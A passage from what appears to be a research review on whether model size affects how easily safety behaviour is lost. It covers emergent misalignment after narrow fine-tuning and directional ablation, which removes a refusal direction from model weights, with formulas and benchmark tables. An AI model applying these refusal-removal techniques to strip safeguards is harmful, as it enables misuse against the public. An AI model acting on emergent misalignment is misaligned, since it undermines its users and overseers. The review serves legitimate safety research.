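| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 | 0.105 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 | 0.172 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 | 0.083 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 | 0.643 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 | 0.032 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 | 0.088 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 | 0.275 | −1.7 | −4.1 |

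Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship between model size and the broad shift, and the correlation between the shift and log size in these figures is about −0.15. Comparisons within the same family are consistent with this, as the shift is slightly smaller in the larger Qwen3 model and practically equal in the two Gemma 3 models. In both pairs, the larger model shifted less on requests for dangerous content, where either a refusal or a safe answer counts as good behaviour.

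The flat trend is based on a single seed for each combination of model and dataset, so the published error margins leave out variation between training runs, which was large in Schreiber and Goldstein's results. The near-zero shift in Qwen3.8 may come from its architecture, because only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention and the fine-tuning left the corresponding part of the other 48 unchanged. Without this model, there is still no trend (the correlation is about −0.06).

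A model that forgets facts will give more false answers, which could be mistaken for misbehaviour. Capability, measured as the average of three benchmarks on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions, fell by more than five points in Ministral 3 and the smallest Gemma 3, and by no more than 1.7 points in the other models. Domingues and colleagues accept that capability loss may explain part of Ministral's high score. However, the smallest Gemma 3 lost almost as much capability without an unusual shift, and the change in capability does not rise or fall steadily with model size.

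The refusal column matches the GPT-4o result. Both Gemma 3 models refused more often after harmful training, even though they also misbehaved more. Ministral 3, the worst affected, refused only 6.3 points less often. These figures probably understate the loss of refusal on harmful requests, since they also cover trivia and other questions that a model has no reason to refuse.

### Whether a threshold reconciles the studies

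For insecure code, a threshold above 70 billion parameters fits all three studies. Misalignment was rare in Dickson's models. In EMERGE, where no model exceeds 70 billion parameters, insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in much larger models. But EMERGE can't be used to confirm that a threshold exists, because Domingues and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models and so tested no models above that size. They also found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination after training on insecure code, which the original questions did not detect.

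The threshold does not hold as a general rule. Training on medical advice misaligned every open model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, and other datasets produced large shifts in EMERGE models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues cite *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), among other work, as evidence that the effect is robust across model families and scales. That paper introduced datasets of risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the minimum size may depend on how directly the training data suggest bad intentions. Subtle material such as insecure code might then affect only models large enough to generalise from it.

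A threshold of 200 billion parameters also can't explain one disagreement, because both models involved are far smaller. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found in *Thought Crime* (2025) that medical training misaligned about 42% of responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0% to 9% from the 8-billion-parameter one. In EMERGE, the smaller of these two models has the slightly larger average shift. Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models, whereas Domingues and colleagues switched reasoning off and averaged over 13 datasets.

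The surface form of the training data may be another cause of the disagreement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely an artefact of response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If response length can change the result within one model, studies that use different datasets may disagree about the effect of model size for reasons unrelated to size.

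Compliance with harmful requests can rise with size even in a model family where broad misbehaviour does not. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) covers six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which the researchers repeatedly retrained on their own outputs instead of on narrow harmful data. The increase in compliance grew steadily with size. Compliance fell in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT in the largest. Part of this trend arises because the smaller models complied more often to begin with, which left them less room to get worse.

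## Editing out the refusal direction in models from under one billion to a trillion parameters

If a larger model loses refusal quickly during fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether its refusal is fragile or the model just learns fast. Directional ablation avoids this problem because it involves no training, so we can make the same edit to models of different sizes and compare fairly directly how much refusal remains.

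### How the edit works

To find the refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record its activations at the same point in the network. If m₁ is the average activation for the harmful requests and m₀ the average for the harmless ones, the direction is

r = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ |m₁ − m₀|

Dividing by the length of the difference gives r a length of 1. The dot product h·r then measures how far an activation h extends along r, and the edit subtracts that part:

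h′ = h − (h·r)r

In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then h·r = 3, and subtracting the projection gives h′ = (0, 4). This removes the part of h along r and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* shows that editing the weights once so that the network can't write anything along r has the same effect as subtracting the projection on every run. Practitioners call this weight edit "abliteration".

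Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction could represent harm or danger rather than refusal. In the base versions of the four models they checked, harmful requests already activated this direction before any safety training. Safety training may therefore link refusal to a representation the model learned in pretraining.

An edit could also reduce refusal by damaging the model generally. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tests for this by deleting random directions instead. Deleting ten random directions did not change refusal rates in the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, compliance with harmful requests rose from 22% to 45%. Part of the drop in refusal in very small models may therefore come from general damage, which would make refusal look more separable from capability in these models than it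 is.

### Thirteen chat models of up to 72 billion parameters

Arditi and colleagues edited 13 chat models from five families. For each model they tried many directions and kept the one that suppressed refusal best, provided that deleting it barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, deleting the chosen direction cut the share of responses containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%.

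For six of the models, the paper also gives the share of 159 harmful requests that the edited model answered, as judged by an automatic classifier. That share depends heavily on whether the conversation began with the developer's default instructions, known as a system prompt.

| Edited model | Answered with system prompt | Answered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 22.6% | 79.9% |
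| Llama 2, 13 billion | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Size makes no clear difference in the Qwen family. In Llama 2, refusals were easiest to remove from the smallest model, both with and without the system prompt. Without it, the two larger models differed by only 1.9 points, which is within sampling error, since each figure near 60% has a standard error of about 4 points with 159 requests.

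Llama 2's system prompt explicitly instructs the model to avoid harmful content. The edited models may have refused because they were following these instructions, which would be a different mechanism from the one the edit removed. Larger models follow instructions better, which could explain why the larger Llama 2 models refused more often after the edit. But the same instructions made little difference to edited Qwen models, which answered 75.5% of the requests at 7 billion parameters and 78.0% at 14 billion.

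*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also reports that refusal is harder to shift in larger Llama 2 models. The researchers added a refusal vector to the activations of one layer at a time, or subtracted it. The larger the model, the less they could change its answers to multiple-choice questions about refusing. They suspect that the layers after the intervention weaken the vector's effect, and larger models have more of these layers. Directional ablation as Arditi and colleagues applied it doesn't have this weakness, because it deletes the direction at every layer. The study covers three models from one family, so the researchers fitted their curve to only three points.

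Arditi and colleagues ran six benchmarks before and after the edit. The table below shows the average change on five of them and lists TruthfulQA separately, with each family's models in order of size.

| Family and sizes (billions) | Average change on five benchmarks (points) | Change on TruthfulQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | −0.4, −1.1, −0.8, +0.2 | −4.6, −3.7, −2.5, −1.4 |
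| Yi: 6, 34 | −0.2, −0.5 | −5.9, −3.5 |
| Gemma: 2, 7 | 0.0, +0.3 | −5.4, −2.4 |
| Llama 2: 7, 13, 70 | −0.7, −0.4, +0.2 | −3.7, −1.4, −1.0 |
| Llama 3: 8, 70 | −0.9, −0.3 | −3.4, −2.3 |

Most of the changes on the five benchmarks are too small to distinguish from noise. Arditi and colleagues also rejected any direction whose deletion noticeably changed harmless behaviour, which made small losses more likely. The results therefore show that refusal can be removed with little loss of capability at every size up to 72 billion parameters, but not that every edit that removes refusal does so little damage.

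The losses on TruthfulQA shrink with every step up in size in all five families. If size made no difference, a pattern this regular would arise by chance about once in 1,150 times, although that figure overstates the evidence because the pattern was noticed after the fact. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which a less cautious model may answer differently without having lost any knowledge. The trend may therefore mean that the edit affects neighbouring behaviour less in larger models, as the argument from near-orthogonal features would lead us to expect. It does not support the idea that refusal becomes more entangled with competence as models grow.

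Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for models at greater scale.

### Twenty-four models of up to a trillion parameters

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, extended the size range in both directions by editing 24 open-weight models, from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to Moonshot's Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. They used one set of requests to find the refusal direction and edited the same share of layers in every model. They counted refusals of 360 harmful requests by checking the responses for 31 phrases.

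Editing out the refusal direction reduced refusal by 38.9 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but by only 1.4 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. Refusal fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2 and did not fall in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. The largest drop was about 48 points, in the smallest Gemma 3 model. From results like these, Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends on the individual model rather than its size, and that safety training method and architecture predict it best.

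These contrasts show that refusal doesn't become steadily harder to remove as models get larger, but there could still be a trend with many exceptions. The researchers put each model in a high, partial or resistant tier according to how far its refusals fell. A simple check, which they did not make, is to split their 24 models into halves by total parameters, with the boundary at 16 billion. In the smaller half, 9 of the 12 models are in the high tier, compared with 3 of 12 in the larger half. If the models were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Ranking the models by active instead of total parameters moves two of them across the boundary but gives the same counts.

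The models are not independent, though, because most belong to families whose members tend to behave alike. The table lists the tiers within each family from smallest to largest.

| Family | Up to 16 billion | Above 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 4 | High, high, high | Partial, resistant, partial |
| Qwen3 | Partial, high, resistant | Partial, partial, resistant |
| Gemma 3 | High, partial | High |
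| DeepSeek | High | High |
| Phi | High, high | – |
| Mistral | – | Resistant, resistant |
| Others | High | Partial, high |

Both Phi models are small and susceptible, and both Mistral models are large and resistant. Without these two families, 7 of 10 small models and 3 of 10 large ones are susceptible, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18). Among the families with models on both sides of the boundary, only Llama shows a clear decline in susceptibility. Its larger models also come from later releases, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, so generation could explain the decline just as well as size.

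The same inventory only partly supports the claim about better predictors. Suppose someone guessed whether each model is in the high tier by always choosing the more common answer for its group. Grouping by architecture (dense or mixture-of-experts) would give 13 correct guesses out of 24, barely better than the 12 expected without any information. Grouping by the size boundary would give 18, and by training method 19. But the inventory has eight labels for training method, and having more groups makes a good fit more likely by chance. Seven of the eight labels also belong to a single developer, so the effect of a training method is hard to separate from everything else the developer does. Hadetskyi and colleagues based their conclusion on how far refusal fell, which is more informative than the tiers, but they don't list that figure for every model.

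The count is also uncertain because the paper contradicts itself about several models. The text says Llama 4 Maverick and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 both collapsed across all subjects. But the inventory puts Maverick in the partial tier, and although it puts Gemma in the high tier, an appendix gives Gemma a fall of only about 13 points. The text calls GLM-4.7 fully resistant, but the inventory lists it as partial. The paper also says the training method used for every Qwen3 model consistently led to falls of 5 to 8 points, which fits neither the 38.9 nor the 1.4. Moving Maverick up to the high tier would weaken the evidence for a size effect (p ≈ 0.10), while moving Gemma down to partial would strengthen it (p ≈ 0.01).

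### What a small fall in refusal means in this experiment

Hadetskyi and colleagues at the security company Cracken AI wanted a model that would help with authorised security testing but keep its other refusals, so they derived the direction from cybersecurity requests. Only 106 of the 360 test requests concerned cybercrime. In five models that they examined more closely, the cybersecurity direction had cosines of 0.56 to 0.70 with the directions for other subjects. Deleting it would remove about 31% to 49% of the squared length of each of the others. A model that keeps many of its refusals after this edit may therefore still be vulnerable to a more general one.

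The measured effect of the edit on Kimi K2 depended heavily on the test. Its refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51% on the main benchmark, while its refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on the researchers' own test set. The researchers found that edited models complied most with requests similar to those used to find the direction. If larger models separate subjects more finely, a direction found from a narrow range of requests would remove less of their overall refusal than it would in smaller models, even if a direction found from a broad range worked equally well at every size.

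Editing the same share of layers also means making a much bigger change to a larger model. If an edit covered half the layers, it would change 15 layers of a 30-layer model and 40 layers of an 80-layer one, whose layers are usually also wider. But the larger model also keeps more unedited layers that could restore the signal. It isn't obvious which of these matters more, so we can't assume the results reflect the same removal effort at every scale.

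The falls in refusal are also measured in percentage points, so a model that rarely refused before the edit can't fall far. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that the smallest Qwen3 model was not very safe before the edit, which may be why it is only in the partial tier. Measuring the share of its original refusals that each model lost would correct for this, and might strengthen the case for a size effect.

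Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop was in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006. Each model answered 25 questions per subject, or 1,425 in all, so two independent scores near 0.8 would differ by about 0.015 from chance alone. The small changes suggest that removing refusals did little damage to capability in the models that lost many of them, including Kimi K2. Mistral Large lost no refusals, so its score doesn't show how losing them would affect its capability.

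### Newer releases of about the same size

Young compared five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model. The table below gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's on the 972 harmful prompts, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three or four variants of directional ablation. The optimised edit adjusts the weights to make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones, without first estimating a refusal direction.

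| Pair | Parameters (billions) | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.8 | 32 and 27 | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 | 27 and 31 | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 | 32 and 32 | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | 22 and 24 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 | 7 and 4 | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

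After direction-based edits, the newer releases refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than the older ones. In the two Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more by about the same margin before and after the edits. In the Mistral Small pair, the newer model refused 17.9 points more before the edits, but this gap disappeared afterwards.

Much of the remaining variation could be noise, because each edit involves a partly random search for good settings. When Young repeated all ten searches on the 7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, the refusal rate after the edit changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. In that pair, the apparent effect of generation on the optimised edit fell from 14.2 points in the first run to zero in the second.

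Those repeats imply a standard deviation of about 9.2 points for a single edited model. When a comparison averages three edits on each side, the standard deviation of the difference is 9.2 × √(2 ÷ 3), or about 7.5 points, so chance can easily produce differences of up to 15 points. Only the rises in OLMo and the small Qwen pair stand out by this standard. When Young instead assumed that random variation is smaller for refusal rates close to 0% or 100%, only the OLMo rise remained clear. Even that result depends on a variance estimated from small models, because Young ran each search only once on the larger ones.

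The five pairs compare generations more than sizes, because the models in each pair are similar in size and were released 9 to 23 months apart. The one clear increase in residual refusal is in the OLMo pair, where both models have 32 billion parameters, so parameter count can't explain it. Young mentions evidence from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that ablating a single direction is less effective when refusals begin with more varied words. The rebound theory of Huang and colleagues also favours varied refusals, though it concerns fine-tuning. Neither explanation has been tested directly in the 32-billion-parameter models.

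The results for some of the other pairs depended on the choice of test prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from requests for malicious code. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on these prompts, but 6.8 points less on the other 772. The OLMo rise appeared on both sets.

Young's results also allow one comparison of size within a single generation, because Qwen2.5 appears in two pairs. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused.

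| Edit | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Difference of means | 20.6% | 47.4% |
| Variant designed to limit side effects | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Variant that removes several directions | 12.2% | 42.7% |
| Optimised edit | 4.7% | 6.1% |

The three direction-based edits left an average refusal rate of 15.5% in the smaller model and 31.3% in the larger one. The 15.8-point difference is about as large as chance could produce, and it shrinks to about 11 points after allowing for the larger model's higher refusal rate before editing. One of the three edits worked better on the larger model, so an auditor who tried only one method could conclude that refusal is either harder or easier to remove from larger models, depending on the method.

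### Chance differences between training runs

Results can vary between repeated searches on one finished model, and also when the model is trained again from scratch. The second kind of variation matters because developers normally release only one model of each size. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They used 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per mixture and two rounds of safety training per run. Models trained on the same mixture differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples.

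The pretraining data mixture explained 49% of the variation in jailbreak success rates, the pretraining run another 32%, and the order of examples in later training the remaining 19%. The confidence intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the data mixture), but chance clearly contributed a substantial share, even though every model had the same size, architecture and safety data.

Chance also affected which jailbreaks worked. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model did not refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Models with 150 and 300 million parameters showed the same pattern.

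These experiments used jailbreak prompts rather than directional ablation, and none of the models was larger than 1 billion parameters, so they can't show whether chance differences between training runs could explain a contrast as large as the one between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. But they make it risky to attribute such a contrast to size when each size is represented by a single training run. The same caution applies to the contrast between Kimi K2 and Mistral Large, which also have different developers.

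### Refusal that is spread out or fused with competence

If a model still refuses most harmful requests after an edit, its refusal may be inseparable from its competence, or the edit may have missed part of the mechanism. The remaining refusals alone don't show which explanation is right, but a stronger edit can help. Suppose two models score 80 on a benchmark and still refuse 60% of harmful requests after a weak edit, and stronger edits then reduce refusal to 2% in both. If one model still scores 79, the weak edit had missed part of its refusal mechanism. If the other drops to 55, and no alternative edit avoids the drop, its refusal is probably inseparable from skills that the benchmark tests.

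Young's simple difference-of-means edit failed to reduce refusals in Gemma 4, whose refusal rate was 89.3% before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimised edit reduced the rate to 0.6%. Average capability across five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points in all 42 models in Young's main comparison, including Gemma 4. Nearly all of Gemma 4's refusals could therefore be removed with at most a modest loss of capability.

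Olmo 3.1 is similar. It showed the clearest rise over its predecessor, with between 41.7% and 68.3% refusal remaining after the direction-based edits. But someone else had already published an edited version that refused only 0.7% of the prompts and whose average capability was within 1 point of the original's. Young's results for this pair show that newer refusals can be harder to remove with a particular method, but not that the model's performance depends on those refusals.

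A large capability loss can also come from a poor edit. Young modified one direction-based method to suit how Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's outputs. In Gemma 4, this reduced refusal by a further 19.9 points but lowered average capability by 21.4 points. About 20% refusal remained, far more than after the optimised edit, which also reduced capability much less. If Young had not tried another method, the capability loss would have looked like strong evidence of entanglement.

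Hadetskyi and colleagues argue that refusal is spread widely across layers and experts in trillion-parameter models, so editing a few middle layers is no longer enough. They base this on comparing ways to place the edit in nine models. The pattern they attribute to wide distribution was about as strong in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models as in Kimi K2. The comparison therefore supports the claim that refusal is spread out in many recent models, but not that it spreads further as models grow. They also report that public versions of Kimi K2 refuse only 0% to 20% of requests across all subjects, and that other tools can remove Mistral Large's refusals. These results suggest that neither model is inherently resistant, but they do not show how much capability a model at that scale loses after a broad edit.

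Refusal may also be spread over several directions at the same point in the network. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, deleting one difference-of-means direction made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 comply with 65% of harmful requests, and deleting five directions found by another method raised this to 96%. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, compliance rose from 80% to 94%, though random deletions also increased compliance in that model. Refusal can apparently involve several directions even in models of this size.

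Other work suggests that a model can have several refusal directions without having several independent refusal mechanisms. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one dimension is enough to control refusals triggered by safety training, and that several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in more general contexts, even five dimensions were not reliably enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found, according to Young's summary, that different refusal directions gave nearly the same balance between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. If many directions lead to the same mechanism, finding more of them in a larger model may not mean that its refusals are harder to remove.

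An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to how many directions refusal occupies. Young lists several, including later layers that compensate for the deleted signal, architectures that restore part of it, and a badly estimated direction. Any of these could vary with model size. Young also switched reasoning off in every model, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning might still lead a model to refuse after it has lost its initial tendency to do so.

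## Capability lost when refusal is removed

Removing the refusal direction has lowered most models' scores on standard benchmarks only slightly. Arditi and colleagues found changes close to noise in models with up to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to a trillion parameters, MMLU scores fell by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers using other tests have found larger losses, in one case more than a quarter of the original score, and they disagree about the cause. Refusal may share part of its mechanism with other skills, or the edits may be imprecise and do unnecessary damage. Only a shared mechanism would make refusal less separable from capability, but imprecise edits can produce the same benchmark results. Either problem could get worse as models get larger.

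### Reasoning models on hard tests

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether reasoning affects refusal in four open-weight reasoning models. They had each model reason about each of 1,946 prompts five times, then sampled five answers from each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed with one another much more than answers that followed different reasoning, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

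The researchers also studied prompts that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model answered or refused. In the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the outcome was determined more gradually.

They then estimated two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the reasoning. The table shows how often each model refused 487 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. A StrongREJECT score below 0.4 counted as a refusal.

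| Model | Before any edit | After deleting the prompt direction | After deleting the reasoning direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The edit removed most refusals even with explicit reasoning. It was less reliable on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, where average StrongREJECT scores after the edit ranged from 0.29 to 0.89.

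Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted the reasoning direction and then measured capability on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 falls would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Individual losses are less certain, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

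The researchers interpret the losses as a sign that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. However, they chose the edit that best removed refusals while keeping the output coherent and complete. They did not use Arditi and colleagues' further check on harmless requests, so they could have chosen a more damaging edit.

Some of the loss may also come from reasoning that never reaches an answer. On the harmful test requests, the share of unfinished reasoning in gpt-oss rose from 2.4% to 4.1% after the researchers deleted the reasoning direction. It rose to 39.9% after they deleted the prompt direction, which often made the model repeat itself endlessly or produce gibberish.

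These four models aren't enough to determine how the loss changes with size, because three have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the fourth differs from them in developer, architecture and safety training as well as size.

### Arithmetic after three kinds of edit

Comparing several edits of the same model is a better way to tell entanglement from damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) did this before the study of newer and older releases. Young's comparison covers 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but for most of them it reports only which editing software runs. It gives benchmark scores before and after editing for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, so this isn't a size series either.

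One method searches automatically for an edit that removes many refusals while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. The other two edit the model in a single pass. Each cell of the table gives the change on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, followed by the change on MMLU, both in percentage points.

| Model | Searched edit | Single-pass edit A | Single-pass edit B |
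|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | −4.5, −0.5 | −1.0, −0.4 | −0.2, 0.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −0.2, −0.3 | −0.9, −0.8 | −0.2, −0.3 |
| Yi 1.5, 9 billion | −18.8, −1.6 | +1.5, −0.7 | −0.4, 0.0 |

The standard error of a GSM8K score is about 1.3 points, so noise could explain Yi's gain of 1.5 points but not its loss of 18.8. However, each result comes from one run, and repeated searches gave noticeably different refusal rates in Young's later study, so a second search on Yi might also have caused a different loss.

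Young suggests refusal may overlap with mathematical reasoning. The single-pass edits left Yi's mathematics intact, which suggests any overlap is avoidable. But those edits may also have removed fewer refusals. Young's main results give refusal rates only for the searched edit, after which Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful requests. Without rates for the single-pass edits, we can't compare the three methods at the same level of refusal.

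The searched edit does offer one clue that poor editing causes damage. Young measured how much it changed the probabilities of the first token in responses to harmless requests, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) ÷ Q(i)]

Here P and Q are the two models' probabilities for each possible token, and the divergence is zero if they match. Across eight models, those that still refused most often after the edit had also changed most (r = 0.87). If removing refusal itself caused capability loss, the models that lost the most refusals should have changed most. In the worst cases, the edit apparently missed much of the refusal mechanism and disturbed other behaviour instead.

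### What a multiple-choice test can miss

Under the searched edit, Yi lost 26.5% of its mathematics score but only 2.3% of its MMLU score. One reason for such a gap is that a word problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never corrects a mistake, it gets all n steps right with probability

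pⁿ

Suppose an edit lowers p, the probability of getting each step right, from 0.99 to 0.98. The success rate on a one-step question falls by 1%, which is hard to detect. On a 50-step problem it falls from 60.5% to 36.4%, a relative loss of 40%. A fall of 2.3% per step would reduce the success rate on a 13-step problem by about 26%, close to Yi's loss in mathematics. This comparison is only illustrative, because MMLU doesn't measure the reliability of single steps.

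Task length matters when comparing models of different sizes because people use larger models for longer tasks. If researchers test a small model on short questions and a large one on long problems, the same damage per step will look like a greater loss of capability in the large model. A large model might also correct more of its mistakes, which would reduce its loss.

Multiple-choice scoring can also hide changes in probability, because many tests take the most probable option as the model's answer. If an edit reduces the probability of the correct option from 90% to 50% and spreads the rest over three wrong options, the score stays the same. The same change could produce many more mistakes when the model generates text by sampling.

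Some changes don't involve right or wrong answers. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models bet on whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, based on the same written briefings. Short-term share prices are so hard to predict that differences between models would reflect inclination more than skill. Fafuła compared the original and edited versions of two mixture-of-experts models, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 30 billion, and collected 21,600 decisions over 18 weeks of market data. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

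The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen3 7.4 points more often. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen3. A general loss of inhibition wouldn't explain these opposite changes. Both edited models still formatted every answer correctly. The main sign of lost skill was that the share of Gemma's answers naming a specific price or level that would change its decision fell from 95% to 85%.

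Fafuła did not include a random edit of similar strength, so the extra optimism may not be specific to removing refusal. The two models are also too close in size to show a trend.

The same work shows that software problems can look like damage from an edit. Fafuła discarded the first run of the edited Gemma because the outdated template supplied with it had garbled its instructions. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed with different software, and its main finding did not hold up in the cleaner comparison. Researchers who download edited models instead of making their own could mistake such problems for capability lost by removing refusal.

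### A more precisely estimated direction

Cristofano (2026) argues in *Surgical Refusal Ablation* that much of the apparent damage comes from a badly estimated refusal direction, which also contains features of writing style and useful skills. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL vision-language model, the estimated direction had cosines of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding. Deleting it would remove about 5% of the logic direction's squared length and 3% of the coding direction's, compared with about 0.05% for deleting a random direction in a 2,048-dimensional space.

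Cristofano's refined edit first removes the part of the refusal direction that overlaps with skills and writing style. The study includes three sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of Ministral. The table shows refusal rates and the percentage change in perplexity on ordinary text (higher is worse).

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after standard edit | Perplexity change, standard edit | Refusal after refined edit | Perplexity change, refined edit |
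|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 83.3% | 0.0% | +21.6% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 84.0% | 0.0% | +6.7% | 0.0% | −0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 93.8% | 42.0% | +11.6% | 2.0% | +0.1% |
| Ministral, 3 billion | 95.5% | 0.0% | +0.2% | 2.0% | +0.3% |
| Ministral, 14 billion | 91.9% | 12.0% | +7.1% | 0.0% | +0.3% |

The standard edit reduced predictive ability more in the larger Ministral model than in the smaller one, and it left more refusals in place. The refined edit removed all of the larger model's refusals and raised its perplexity by only 0.3%, about the same as in the smaller model. The larger model's refusal therefore seemed more entangled with competence only because of the standard edit. In the Qwen3-VL models, the standard edit did the most damage at 2 billion parameters and the least at 4 billion, so damage did not rise steadily with size.

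The standard edit left many refusals only in the largest model of each family. Cristofano suggests that refusal becomes more abstract as models grow, so estimating its direction with a simple difference between averages captures more of the wording of harmful requests and less of the refusal itself. This hypothesis is about estimating the direction and does not imply that a larger model needs its refusals to perform well.

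The refined method also repeats the edit, focusing on requests the model still refuses. If Cristofano applied the standard edit only once, part of the improvement may come from the repetition.

A small change in perplexity also does not guarantee that the model can still solve problems. Cristofano found that perplexity on mathematics and code fell in most cases after the refined edit and rose by at most 0.04, but did not test whether the models solved the problems. There are no such figures for the standard edit, so the results don't show how much mathematical or coding ability it destroyed. Measures of general disturbance also rank the models differently. The standard edit changed first-token probabilities most in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model (a KL divergence of 2.09), but raised perplexity less there than in the other two Qwen3-VL models.

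### Fine-tuning with a limit on lost capability

Fine-tuning can damage capability too, and *TamperBench* measures that damage alongside the loss of safety. Its main experiment covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, two of which use harmless data, and the ninth disturbs a model's activations while it runs.

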